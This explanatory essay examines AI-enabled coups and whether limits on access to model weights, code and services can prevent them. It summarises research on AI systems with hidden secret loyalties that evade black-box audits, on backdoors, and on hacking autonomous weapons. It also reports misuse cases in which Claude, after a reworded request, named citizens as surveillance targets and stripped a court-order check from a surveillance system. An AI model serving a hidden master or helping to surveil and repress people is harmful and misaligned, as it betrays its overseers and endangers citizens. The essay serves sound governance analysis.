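# Using AI to Seize or Control a Country, and Whether Access Barriers Can Prevent It

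## What does it take to control a country, and what is there to lock away?

People who want to take over a country, or to keep ruling one against its people's will, need other people's help. Artificial intelligence may reduce that need, because an AI system could do some of the work of soldiers, police officers, officials and informants. The most direct form of this danger is the AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that would otherwise require many human supporters. Rulers already in office, armed groups and hostile foreign states might also use AI to take or keep control of a country.

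One defence is to keep such people away from the AI they would need. An access barrier is any technical measure that limits who can obtain or use an AI model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) or the files that make it up. For example, companies check their customers, give powerful models to a few chosen users first, and guard the files against theft. How well these barriers work depends on what a would-be ruler needs to control a state and on what the barriers restrict.

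### Seizing, holding and disrupting

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators "seize and hold power for at least seven days". The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union in 1991 held power for three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to judging whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because coup leaders seldom tell the truth about their aims.

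About half of all coup attempts pass this test. *Coups and regimes*, an online analysis of coup data, counts 491 attempts since 1950 and 245 successes, in more than 12,000 country-years. This success rate probably overstates how well coups work, because plotters who expect to fail tend not to start, and Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never came into the open.

Staying in the palace for a week is a weak test of whether someone controls a country. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard until 2023, when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. He has since dissolved the political parties and extended his rule to at least 2030, according to The Conversation's *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (2026). On 29 August 2026, soldiers from his own army attacked sites across the capital. Some had come from the front against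 jihadist insurgents, where they were short of supplies and taking heavy losses. Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) reports that the presidential guard pushed them back from the palace and that state television went off the air for just over an hour. A diplomatic source told AFP that the guard had needed Russian help to retake the air base. Powell and Thyne have tentatively recorded the attack as a coup attempt in their data.

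Three years after seizing power, Tchiani still needed new laws, a foreign protector and a favoured guard with the best equipment to hold it. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes much the same arrangement under the juntas in neighbouring Mali and Burkina Faso, along with purges of officers.

Rulers who never staged a coup also need to keep control of a country. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 "self-coups" from their list of candidate coups because nobody was trying to unseat the executive. In these cases, a sitting leader tried to take powers the constitution did not give him. Excluding them makes sense for a dataset about coups, but they matter a great deal for AI because a sitting leader already has ministries, a budget and an army that will buy AI systems anyway.

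Disrupting a state is different from controlling it, and easier. In Mali in 2026, an offensive by the jihadist group JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front reached the capital and killed the defence minister, but the junta's leader, Assimi Goïta, took over the defence ministry and stayed in power. An assassination or a long power cut can also do terrible harm while leaving the same people in charge of the army and tax offices. Scholars have often confused the two. Among the alleged coups in 14 earlier datasets, Powell and Thyne found 153 that were really insurgent fighting and 25 that were assassination attempts. Disruption can make a seizure of power possible, and an armed group can hold a region without taking the capital, but holding even a region requires someone to give orders that others carry out.

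### Why rulers need people, and what refusal does

A surprisingly small group can seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points to past coups that succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why other forces don't intervene, using worldwide data and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven coup attempts in Ghana.

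Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who hears shooting in the capital has to guess which side the rest of the army will take, and he will join that side to avoid fighting his colleagues for a lost cause. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of the book, explains that plotters therefore win by making everyone believe they have already won, which is why the main radio station is often what they try to seize first. This also explains why most coups shed little blood. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

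High rank is not enough to seize power. The Soviet coup of 1991 failed although the senior officers supported it. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A seizure of power therefore needs few active participants but depends on a great many other people not intervening, and any of them could decide to intervene.

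A ruler needs people's active cooperation every day to stay in power. Hannah Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers: "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed" (reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over their work, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that states have needed their citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army. That need gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights to citizens. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to them.

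A government's dependence on the people in its security apparatus, by which Kulveit and colleagues mean the police, the intelligence services and the military, restrains it in two ways. First, it cannot do too much harm to its own forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because those forces can overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Second, the forces have the discretion to refuse orders, whether as a whole army or as individual soldiers.

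Romania in 1989 shows both at once. Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force against the population, and within three days the dictator was under arrest. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, tells this story and then warns against taking it as typical. His data cover all the authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In 303 cases he could establish how it happened:

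| How the leader lost power | Number of leaders |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

More than two-thirds, then, were overthrown by people from the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. A dictator needs the support of what Svolik calls the ruling coalition, the people who, jointly with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. Only their threat to replace him can effectively deter him from taking more power at their expense.

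Refusal is a valuable limit on what one ruler can do, but the people who refuse may want power for themselves, so these figures are not a record of soldiers protecting the public. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia came to power by removing his predecessor, and Tchiani was the officer whose job was to guard Bazoum. The limit can also weaken. Svolik argues that if a dictator gets away with several grabs for power, his allies may lose the capacity to stop him at all, as Stalin's did. Roger Berkowitz, in his commentary on Arendt's passage, writes that governments in Bahrain and Syria met the Arab Spring with unlimited violence and survived it, though he thought Assad's power in Syria "irreparably diminished".

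Arendt allowed that one development, robot soldiers, could end this dependence altogether. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) quotes a prediction that they would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by decades at least. Berkowitz notes that somebody must still build, program and maintain such machines, but that a programmer or an electrician will find it much easier to justify his work than a man whose job is to arrest and kill dissenters. If AI can take over enough of the work of people who might refuse, control of the AI becomes a large part of control of the state.

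### Source code, agent frameworks, weights and services

Journalists and politicians use "AI code" loosely to mean four different things, and someone who gets one of them may be no closer to having the others.

Source code is the programs that programmers write to train, run or direct a model. Someone who obtains a developer's training code learns how that company builds its models, but still needs training data and computing hardware to produce one. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A copy of the code is therefore valuable to a rival company or a large state but of little use to a colonel with a few battalions. Nobody can take the copy back, although it loses value as the developer's methods change.

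An agent framework is software that connects a model to tools and lets it pursue a goal over many steps. With one, a model that would otherwise only answer questions can search files, run programs, send messages and act on the results. A plotter who wants AI to do the work of a staff would want a framework, but it does nothing without a model. Many frameworks are already public, and a competent programmer can write a simple one, so withholding a particular framework probably delays a determined person only a little. Once someone has copied a framework, no one can take it back. But if it relies on a model that a company runs, the company can cut off access to the model, and the framework will stop working until its owner connects another.

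Weights are the numbers a model learns during an expensive training run, billions of them in a large model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer, copy it, and alter it, including by removing its safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get it to do). A small model fits on a laptop, but the largest need many specialised chips and people who know how to run them. The developer cannot delete the weights from someone else's machine or see what they are being used for. It can only withhold the next version, so the copy stays as capable as it was while newer models overtake it.

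Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone may download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. "Open source", by contrast, means that the source code is public. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that a model such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can be both. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

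Access to a running service is the weakest form of possession. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and customers send requests and receive answers. They need no hardware of their own and may be using the best model in the world, but they must accept the provider's terms. Those terms can also restrict honest users. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

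A service is also the only one of the four that a provider can fully withdraw. After finding that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts engaging in misuse. A ban stops further requests but does not recover answers the customer has already saved.

### Five kinds of attacker

How much an access barrier can do depends on whether the attacker already has access to powerful AI. Forethought focuses on leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, who can get access without breaking in. Other people would have to become customers, steal the AI or download what is already public.

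| Attacker | Access at the start | What could still stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Insider or owner | Some or all of the weights, source code and internal systems, perhaps including versions with few safeguards | Colleagues, and controls that bind senior staff as well as junior |
| Government with authority over the developer | The power to obtain access by law, contract or pressure | Courts, legislators, or refusal by the company and its staff |
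| Ordinary customer | An account on a service, under the provider's safeguards | The provider, by refusing requests or closing the account |
| Thief | None, until a break-in or a bribe succeeds | Security before the theft; afterwards, mainly a lack of hardware or skill |
| Downloader of public models | Weights to run and alter on hardware of the attacker's choice | The limits of the model and of the available hardware |

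The kinds can overlap, and a person can move from one to another. An employee who copies weights for a foreign intelligence service is an insider working for a thief, and a customer whose account the provider closes can immediately download a public model. Insiders also differ in their access. An engineer may be able to reach some systems but not others, while a chief executive may be able to demand access to all of them.

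Political power at home does not determine which kind a ruler belongs to. Niger's junta commands an army and a television station but has no authority over the American companies that make the leading closed models, whereas the US government can summon those companies' executives. The junta would have to buy access to one of those models, steal one, or make do with a public model.

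## How could a small group use AI to take over a state?

In an April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a handful of people, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They wrote that AI would notably raise the risk of a coup only once it was far more capable than it was then. They then asked how a few people could gain exclusive control of such systems and what they could do with them.

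### What the AI would have to be able to do

Forethought assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence (breaking into or disabling computer systems). It also assumes these systems can persuade people, do the work of a government department and control robots that fully replace soldiers.

A ruler can already hire excellent strategists and hackers, but only so many of them. Forethought uses an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10^23 computing operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run somewhere between these two numbers of copies:

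- 10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 10^6, or one million
- 10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10^10, or ten billion

Each copy could work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so one that thought ten times as fast as a person would do 30 workdays' worth of human thinking in a day. But the same chips can run either many slow copies or fewer fast ones, so the company would have to choose between speed and numbers.

The second answer is ten thousand times the first, which shows how rough the calculation is. It also leaves out whether a million copies of one system would be as useful as a million different people.

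The abilities may also arrive at different times. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Davidson says he was surprised by how well models did in early studies of AI persuasion. He expects strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answer and the developer can train on the result. A political manoeuvre plays out over months in a complicated society, and nobody can rerun it thousands of times to see which version works.

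Forethought replies that AI may soon automate AI research, so the missing abilities could all appear at around the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, which is a reason to expect research to speed up suddenly and enormously once the two amounts are comparable.

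### How a few people could end up controlling it

Forethought concedes that if everyone had capable AI, different groups could keep one another in check. Its report therefore concentrates on three risk factors that would give a few people an advantage over everyone else.

One way is to use an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. An AI system that replaces a soldier or an official may follow any order unless its developers design it to refuse some. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

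An army could buy robots that obey the head of state without anyone planning a coup at the time. Any head of state would like obedient machines, and a better rule than obedience is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may not know enough about events to judge. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was plainly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text would make a robot army loyal to the president illegal, because its drafters never considered one.

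AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is a chief executive who has already replaced his staff with AI systems that obey him. He could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that, until a later model was running government offices or weapons.

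Building a secretly loyal AI system would be much harder than planting a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would have to work out what would help its master, and when to do nothing, in situations nobody had foreseen. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with such loyalties. Auditors with only outside access to the models seldom detected the loyalties, but checks of the training data reliably revealed them.

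The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training becomes more expensive, and governments may merge those that remain for national security. A small lead could then become a large one. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. About three years separated GPT-2, whose writing was barely coherent, from ChatGPT.

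Access could narrow inside the leading company too. Its researchers currently use models with few safeguards because their work requires it. If AI replaces those researchers, senior executives may be the only people who still have access to such models.

Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best models could use them to hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker AI.

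*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers three ways a small group could use AI to take power. The group could turn an existing army against the government, build its own force, or use elected office to dismantle the checks on that office.

### A coup through an automated military

This route requires machines that can do soldiers' work without human operators, since a drone pilot could refuse to take part. The armed forces must also have deployed such machines before the coup, though not everywhere, because a small force can be enough. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson argues that 10% of military robots would be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional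 crisis.

That depends on how the designers program the 90%. In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, human soldiers stand aside because they think the plotters have already won. A machine instructed to defend the legislature might not stand aside just because the plotters had captured the radio station.

How a plotter gets command of the machines depends on who he is. A head of state could insist that they obey him. He would need no technical trick, but he would have to win a public argument with generals, legislators and courts.

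A company executive would have to rely on secret loyalties, which Davidson thinks would face a serious technical obstacle. The company's main model would help design hundreds of specialised systems rather than fly every drone itself, and the loyalty would have to carry over into enough of those systems without the military's contractors noticing. Armed forces already worry about Chinese spies in AI companies, so some of their staff would be looking for this kind of tampering. The loyalty would also have to stay hidden for years, because anyone who had kept a copy of an old model could examine it with a test invented later. Davidson says he does not know whether a company could do all this.

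A small group could also try to seize power by hacking the army's machines. Forethought thinks this could work if the attacker had a large lead in cyber offence and most of the machines shared the same flaws, for instance because one company's AI had designed them all in a hurry. The attacker would have to take over or disable many machines at once and keep control while the defenders tried to shut them down. If the army had bought from several independent suppliers, a single flaw would expose far fewer of its machines.

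### A private force built from nothing

Someone who cannot take over the army's machines could try to build their own. Today this would take many workers and a long time, so the state would notice and stop it. Forethought imagines a company that uses AI to automate research and then physical work, and raises trillions of dollars to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones and uses them against the officials who could stop him.

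The AI in this story must invent weapons that can defeat a national army, and robots must produce them with almost no human help. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once production grows, but acknowledges that robots are far from matching people across all tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster thinking to bring the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments. A new weapon needs physical tests before anyone can rely on it to defeat an army.

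Secrecy is just as difficult, since factories need land, electricity and materials. In a footnote, Forethought calls a direct, secret build-up by a chief executive "riskier and less plausible" than building a legitimate industrial empire first and then converting it. The company in the example therefore hides little until the end and relies on the law being slow. Antitrust cases often take years, and in the US a monopoly is legal if the company does nothing anti-competitive to keep it. But a government that feared for its survival could still use its army without waiting for an antitrust ruling. A head of state or senior officer who abused military procurement to equip a personal guard would have an easier time, because the state would supply the money and the factories.

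Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is because the weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains, and because governments buy from several competing companies. AI would remove both protections only if weapons no longer needed soldiers and one or two companies supplied the AI for nearly all of them. This route is the least convincing because so much new technology has to work before the state reacts.

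### An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his power

An elected leader begins with a legal claim to obedience and many supporters. Political scientists call it "backsliding" when such a leader removes the checks on his power step by step. If he removes the last of them, he has carried out a self-coup, which Davidson calls an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and had become authoritarian by 2020.

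AI could help such a leader even without robots. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences that the authorities normally ignore. He could also use AI to replace officials who leak, delay or disobey. This would do the most damage in bodies that exist to restrain him, such as electoral commissions. AI advisers could look for loopholes in the constitution and suggest a respectable reason for each step. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that he might also cancel safeguards that others had put in place to prevent such abuses.

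A small group might not need to abolish elections. 80,000 Hours interviewed Hadshar about a future in which people keep voting and are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

This route works with the least capable AI, because much of the work is reading, writing and administration. It also requires little secrecy, since the leader can claim at every step to be acting within his authority. But his opponents can see what he is doing and have time to respond. Courts can block him, voters can remove him, and officials can resist before he has replaced them. He also still needs people to clear protesters from a square, unless he has loyal machines in the police or the army.

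Davidson therefore thinks that military AI loyal to the leader could be enough for an executive coup, even without a brilliant AI adviser, because the strategy would be obvious. He finds it "a lot less clear" that the adviser would be enough without loyal military AI. The adviser's most useful suggestion might be a way to get such AI into the army. He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk because their rulers have already completed at least half of the steps.

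### What it is worth to have fewer accomplices

On all these routes, AI does work that would otherwise require accomplices, any of whom might expose the plot. Suppose that each of n conspirators independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, through a confession, a boast or a careless message. The probability that they all keep quiet is 0.99^n, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Number of conspirators | Chance of exposure |
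|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

The 1% is an invented figure, so the table illustrates a pattern and does not estimate the risk of any real plot. The table also assumes that each member's chance of exposing the plot is independent, but people in the same plot share leaders, habits and fears. If half of all plots are so close-knit that nobody ever talks, and each member of the other half has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, the average is still 1% per person. But the chance of exposure falls to 43% for 100 people, while for ten people it barely changes, at 9%. Under these assumptions, plotters gain less by cutting their numbers than the simple formula suggests.

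The order of recruitment, by contrast, probably makes a large plot even more likely to leak than the table implies. Plotters approach their most trusted friends first, so the hundredth recruit is likely to be more dangerous to them than the tenth.

The length of a plot affects the risk of exposure as much as the number of plotters does. If the 1% is a monthly risk for each person, ten people who plot for a year face a 70% chance of exposure (1 − 0.99^120), which is higher than the chance for 100 people who plot for one month. AI could therefore protect plotters by shortening their preparations as well as by replacing their accomplices.

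AI systems can also expose a plot. They leave logs, they may refuse, and copies of one model share the same flaws, so their risks are far from independent. Suppose AI replaces 90 of the 100 conspirators, and let q be the chance that the AI as a whole exposes the plot. The total chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.99^10 × (1 − q). This stays below the original 63% with 100 people as long as q is less than about 60%, so even a rather unreliable AI system would be safer for the plotters than the 90 people it replaced.

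The calculation matters most for a company executive, who has no legal excuse for his actions. Davidson says that if a company told all its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the instruction would backfire. An elected leader who works in the open has much less to lose from exposure. He needs to know how many people will go along with him, which the formula does not include.

### Would the usual defences fail?

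*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail.

Plotters would need physical force, because software cannot occupy a building, and the police or the army can reach the chips, drones and power stations they would rely on. Forethought replies that a plotter needs only part of the armed forces. This is a good answer once armies have large numbers of autonomous weapons, but until then people would have to carry out the coup, even if AI planned it and wrote the victory broadcast.

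Forethought describes one coup scenario in an army that is still mostly human. Most of its officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack the system and use it to tell all of these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If the officers believed this, they would stand aside for the reasons Singh gives, and the plotters would need only a few troops of their own. The deception seems fragile, though, because the officers could phone one another.

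The government's defenders will also have AI. Filan raised this in the AXRP interview, and Davidson answered that having good AI would not give defenders control of the government's machines. An opposition party could get excellent advice from its own model, but it could not install that model on the army's robots or give it an official's legal powers. His answer is persuasive if a ruler already commands loyal machines. It is not persuasive if a plotter is relying on being the better strategist or hacker, because defenders with comparable AI could anticipate the plotter's moves and fix the flaws he hoped to exploit.

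Plotters would also have to trust the AI with their lives. If a developer can build a model with a secret loyalty, that model might also be hiding aims of its own. Filan suggested that an executive who was 95% sure of his model might still be put off by a 5% chance of handing the country to an AI, especially as heads of AI companies already live comfortably. The plotters could not easily ask a large staff to supervise the AI, because most of them would oppose the coup.

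Davidson was not convinced, arguing that a company could keep some tests out of the model's training and use them to check whether the model was also deceiving its makers. He also argued that a secret loyalty might not add much danger if the company had already judged the model safe enough to sell widely. He conceded that an executive planning a coup would probably have to push his systems into the military faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of losing control might stop him.

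But this fear restrains only people who feel it. A president who wrongly believed that his robots would always obey him could still use them to overthrow the constitution, and later lose power to them.

Finally, the necessary AI abilities may spread before anyone has a decisive lead. Forethought reports that only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, compared with more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years. Forethought accepts that less wealthy groups can often catch up with a leading model within a year or two, but the cost of staying at the front grows about 2.5-fold each year, so the leaders keep moving ahead.

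The main point of disagreement is whether AI research will accelerate sharply. If progress stays steady, a lead of a few months would probably be too small for a plotter to rely on. If those months brought several years' worth of progress, he might have time to act before courts and legislatures, working at their usual pace, could respond. Once he had installed machines loyal to him, his opponents could no longer catch up by obtaining the same model.

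### How likely is it, and does Claude Mythos change the estimate?

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson estimated 10% and called the number "very made up". He said that a couple of the necessary steps were uncertain and might each have a 40% chance of happening. Multiplying these gives 16%, and he added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a company or the government could attempt a coup. The 10% is best read as meaning that he takes the danger seriously but does not expect a coup.

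Davidson gave that figure before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos could discover and exploit such flaws by itself and carry out multi-stage attacks.

Some people concerned with AI governance have argued that models like Mythos make certain kinds of coup more plausible, because a small group could use one to disable important digital systems at a decisive moment without first recruiting a team of expert hackers. Other developers will probably match the model, and public models may eventually do so too. On this view, an attack on a military's autonomous weapons looks less speculative and more like a near-term threat.

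With Mythos, powerful cyber offence is no longer hypothetical, which makes one of Forethought's assumptions easier to accept. The other conditions have not changed. Nobody can take over a country by hacking its autonomous weapons until its army has enough of them. If rival developers catch up, more groups will be able to cause disruption, but each will find it harder to gain the large lead that Forethought's hacking route requires.

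Disabling a capital's networks could help plotters who already had some troops, by preventing loyal commanders from learning how few the plotters were. It would not make the army obey the attacker. Mythos is therefore a reason to raise the estimated risk somewhat for plots inside an army or a government, but to raise it much less for a group with a powerful model and no soldiers.

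## What have governments and armed groups already done with AI?

Governments, their contractors and at least one group of weapons engineers in a war zone have used AI to watch dissidents, write software for weapons, produce propaganda and break into other governments' computers. These tasks help people take or keep control of a country, but nobody has yet documented a coup in which AI did the plotters' work.

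Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used ordinary versions of Claude. Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos or models of its class, apart from one case of distillation (training one model on another's answers).

### Surveillance

In Mali, a single consultant built a national surveillance system, using Claude for most of the engineering. Anthropic believes the consultant lived in the capital, Bamako, and worked with the state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a speaker who has switched to a new SIM card, flag people who use encryption and infer who is meeting in secret.

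Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed that requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. In the past, a project of this size would have needed a team of engineers, any of whom might have refused to work on it or revealed it. But the consultant still needed data from the phone networks, which a government can demand and an outsider would have to steal.

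Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but Lakana 360 kept working because it runs on local computers with other models. How much it has helped the junta is unclear. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to the system. Surveillance also did not keep jihadist and separatist forces out of the capital in 2026, though Lakana 360 may not have been running by then.

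Chinese officials and contractors used Claude mainly for office work. One religious affairs office compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Each file had to list the person's scandals and anything else that could give officials leverage. According to Anthropic, this work had once taken many teams of analysts, but a single office was now producing thousands of investigations a month.

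Other users worked for the police and state security. A police academy student asked for a report on people who might cause unrest. Claude refused, but after the student reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Control could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. A local state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a manual to teach its staff how to use AI for such work.

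Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator especially looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. Anthropic judges that the operation served the Chinese government and guesses, with low confidence, that a contractor ran it.

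In Iran, two units used Claude to build tools for a shared system of files on individuals. Each file recorded a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and picked out 39 opposition accounts from them. The other unit, in the city of Qom, built a browser extension that was disguised as a guide to prayer times and collected people's identities from social networks. Anthropic has high confidence that both units worked with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. It says that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but often helped write the surveillance software.

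Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

The best evidence that cheaper surveillance can make a ruler safer comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It compared almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

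It is harder to show that these purchases prevented protests, because officials buy the most equipment where they expect the most trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in areas that had invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This is good evidence that those areas became better at suppressing protest, but weaker evidence that the software was responsible, since they may also have tightened their policing in other ways.

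The companies that sold the software also benefited, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than they had before it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it, because a government that was already becoming more repressive would have had more reason to buy.

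The data in *AI-tocracy* end before chatbots became widely available. Facial recognition can identify someone in a crowd, but an official still has to find out who the person is connected to and write a report. The Chinese and Iranian cases suggest that language models now do part of that work.

### Weapons and targeting

The closest thing to an armed group in Anthropic's report is a cell of engineers in northern Yemen, much of which the Houthi movement controls. The cell used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests.

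The engineers test-fired one guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. They were also designing a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic has no evidence that any of their weapons entered service. Before Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation software that works without Claude, so they may be able to continue.

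A small Russian team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic thinks the team was made up of freelancers with ties to a regional university and was not a state body. The team claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this claim.

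The team designed the swarm for the war in Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as the target in demonstrations. Few pilots in that war would refuse to attack the enemy. A weapon that needs no pilot would be more useful to a ruler who wanted to attack his own citizens, because pilots would be more likely to refuse that order.

In China, a military researcher used Claude to write planning software for attacks on air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by their value and vulnerability. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Another Chinese user, probably connected to an arms manufacturer, had Claude draft a proposal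 of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes.

The people in these cases already had the hardware and expertise, so Claude only saved them time and staff. The Chinese and Russian projects were preparations for fighting another country's forces, so they could help with a conquest but would do little for someone trying to seize power at home.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tested how well AI models could do such work, with experiments on finding people and on writing software for simulated drones. In one experiment, the models read invented social media posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. They had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people an investigator would want to pursue. A typical set of posts was 37,000 words long, which would take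 a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

In other experiments, the models had to guess where 6,000 real photographs were taken, and where 1,697 real Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. In the drone experiment, each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and could improve the software after every attempt. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are versions of Claude, and Kimi K3 is Moonshot's open-weight model.

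| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in locating a photograph | 37 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Median error in locating a user's home | 20 km | 22 km | 31 km | 26 km |
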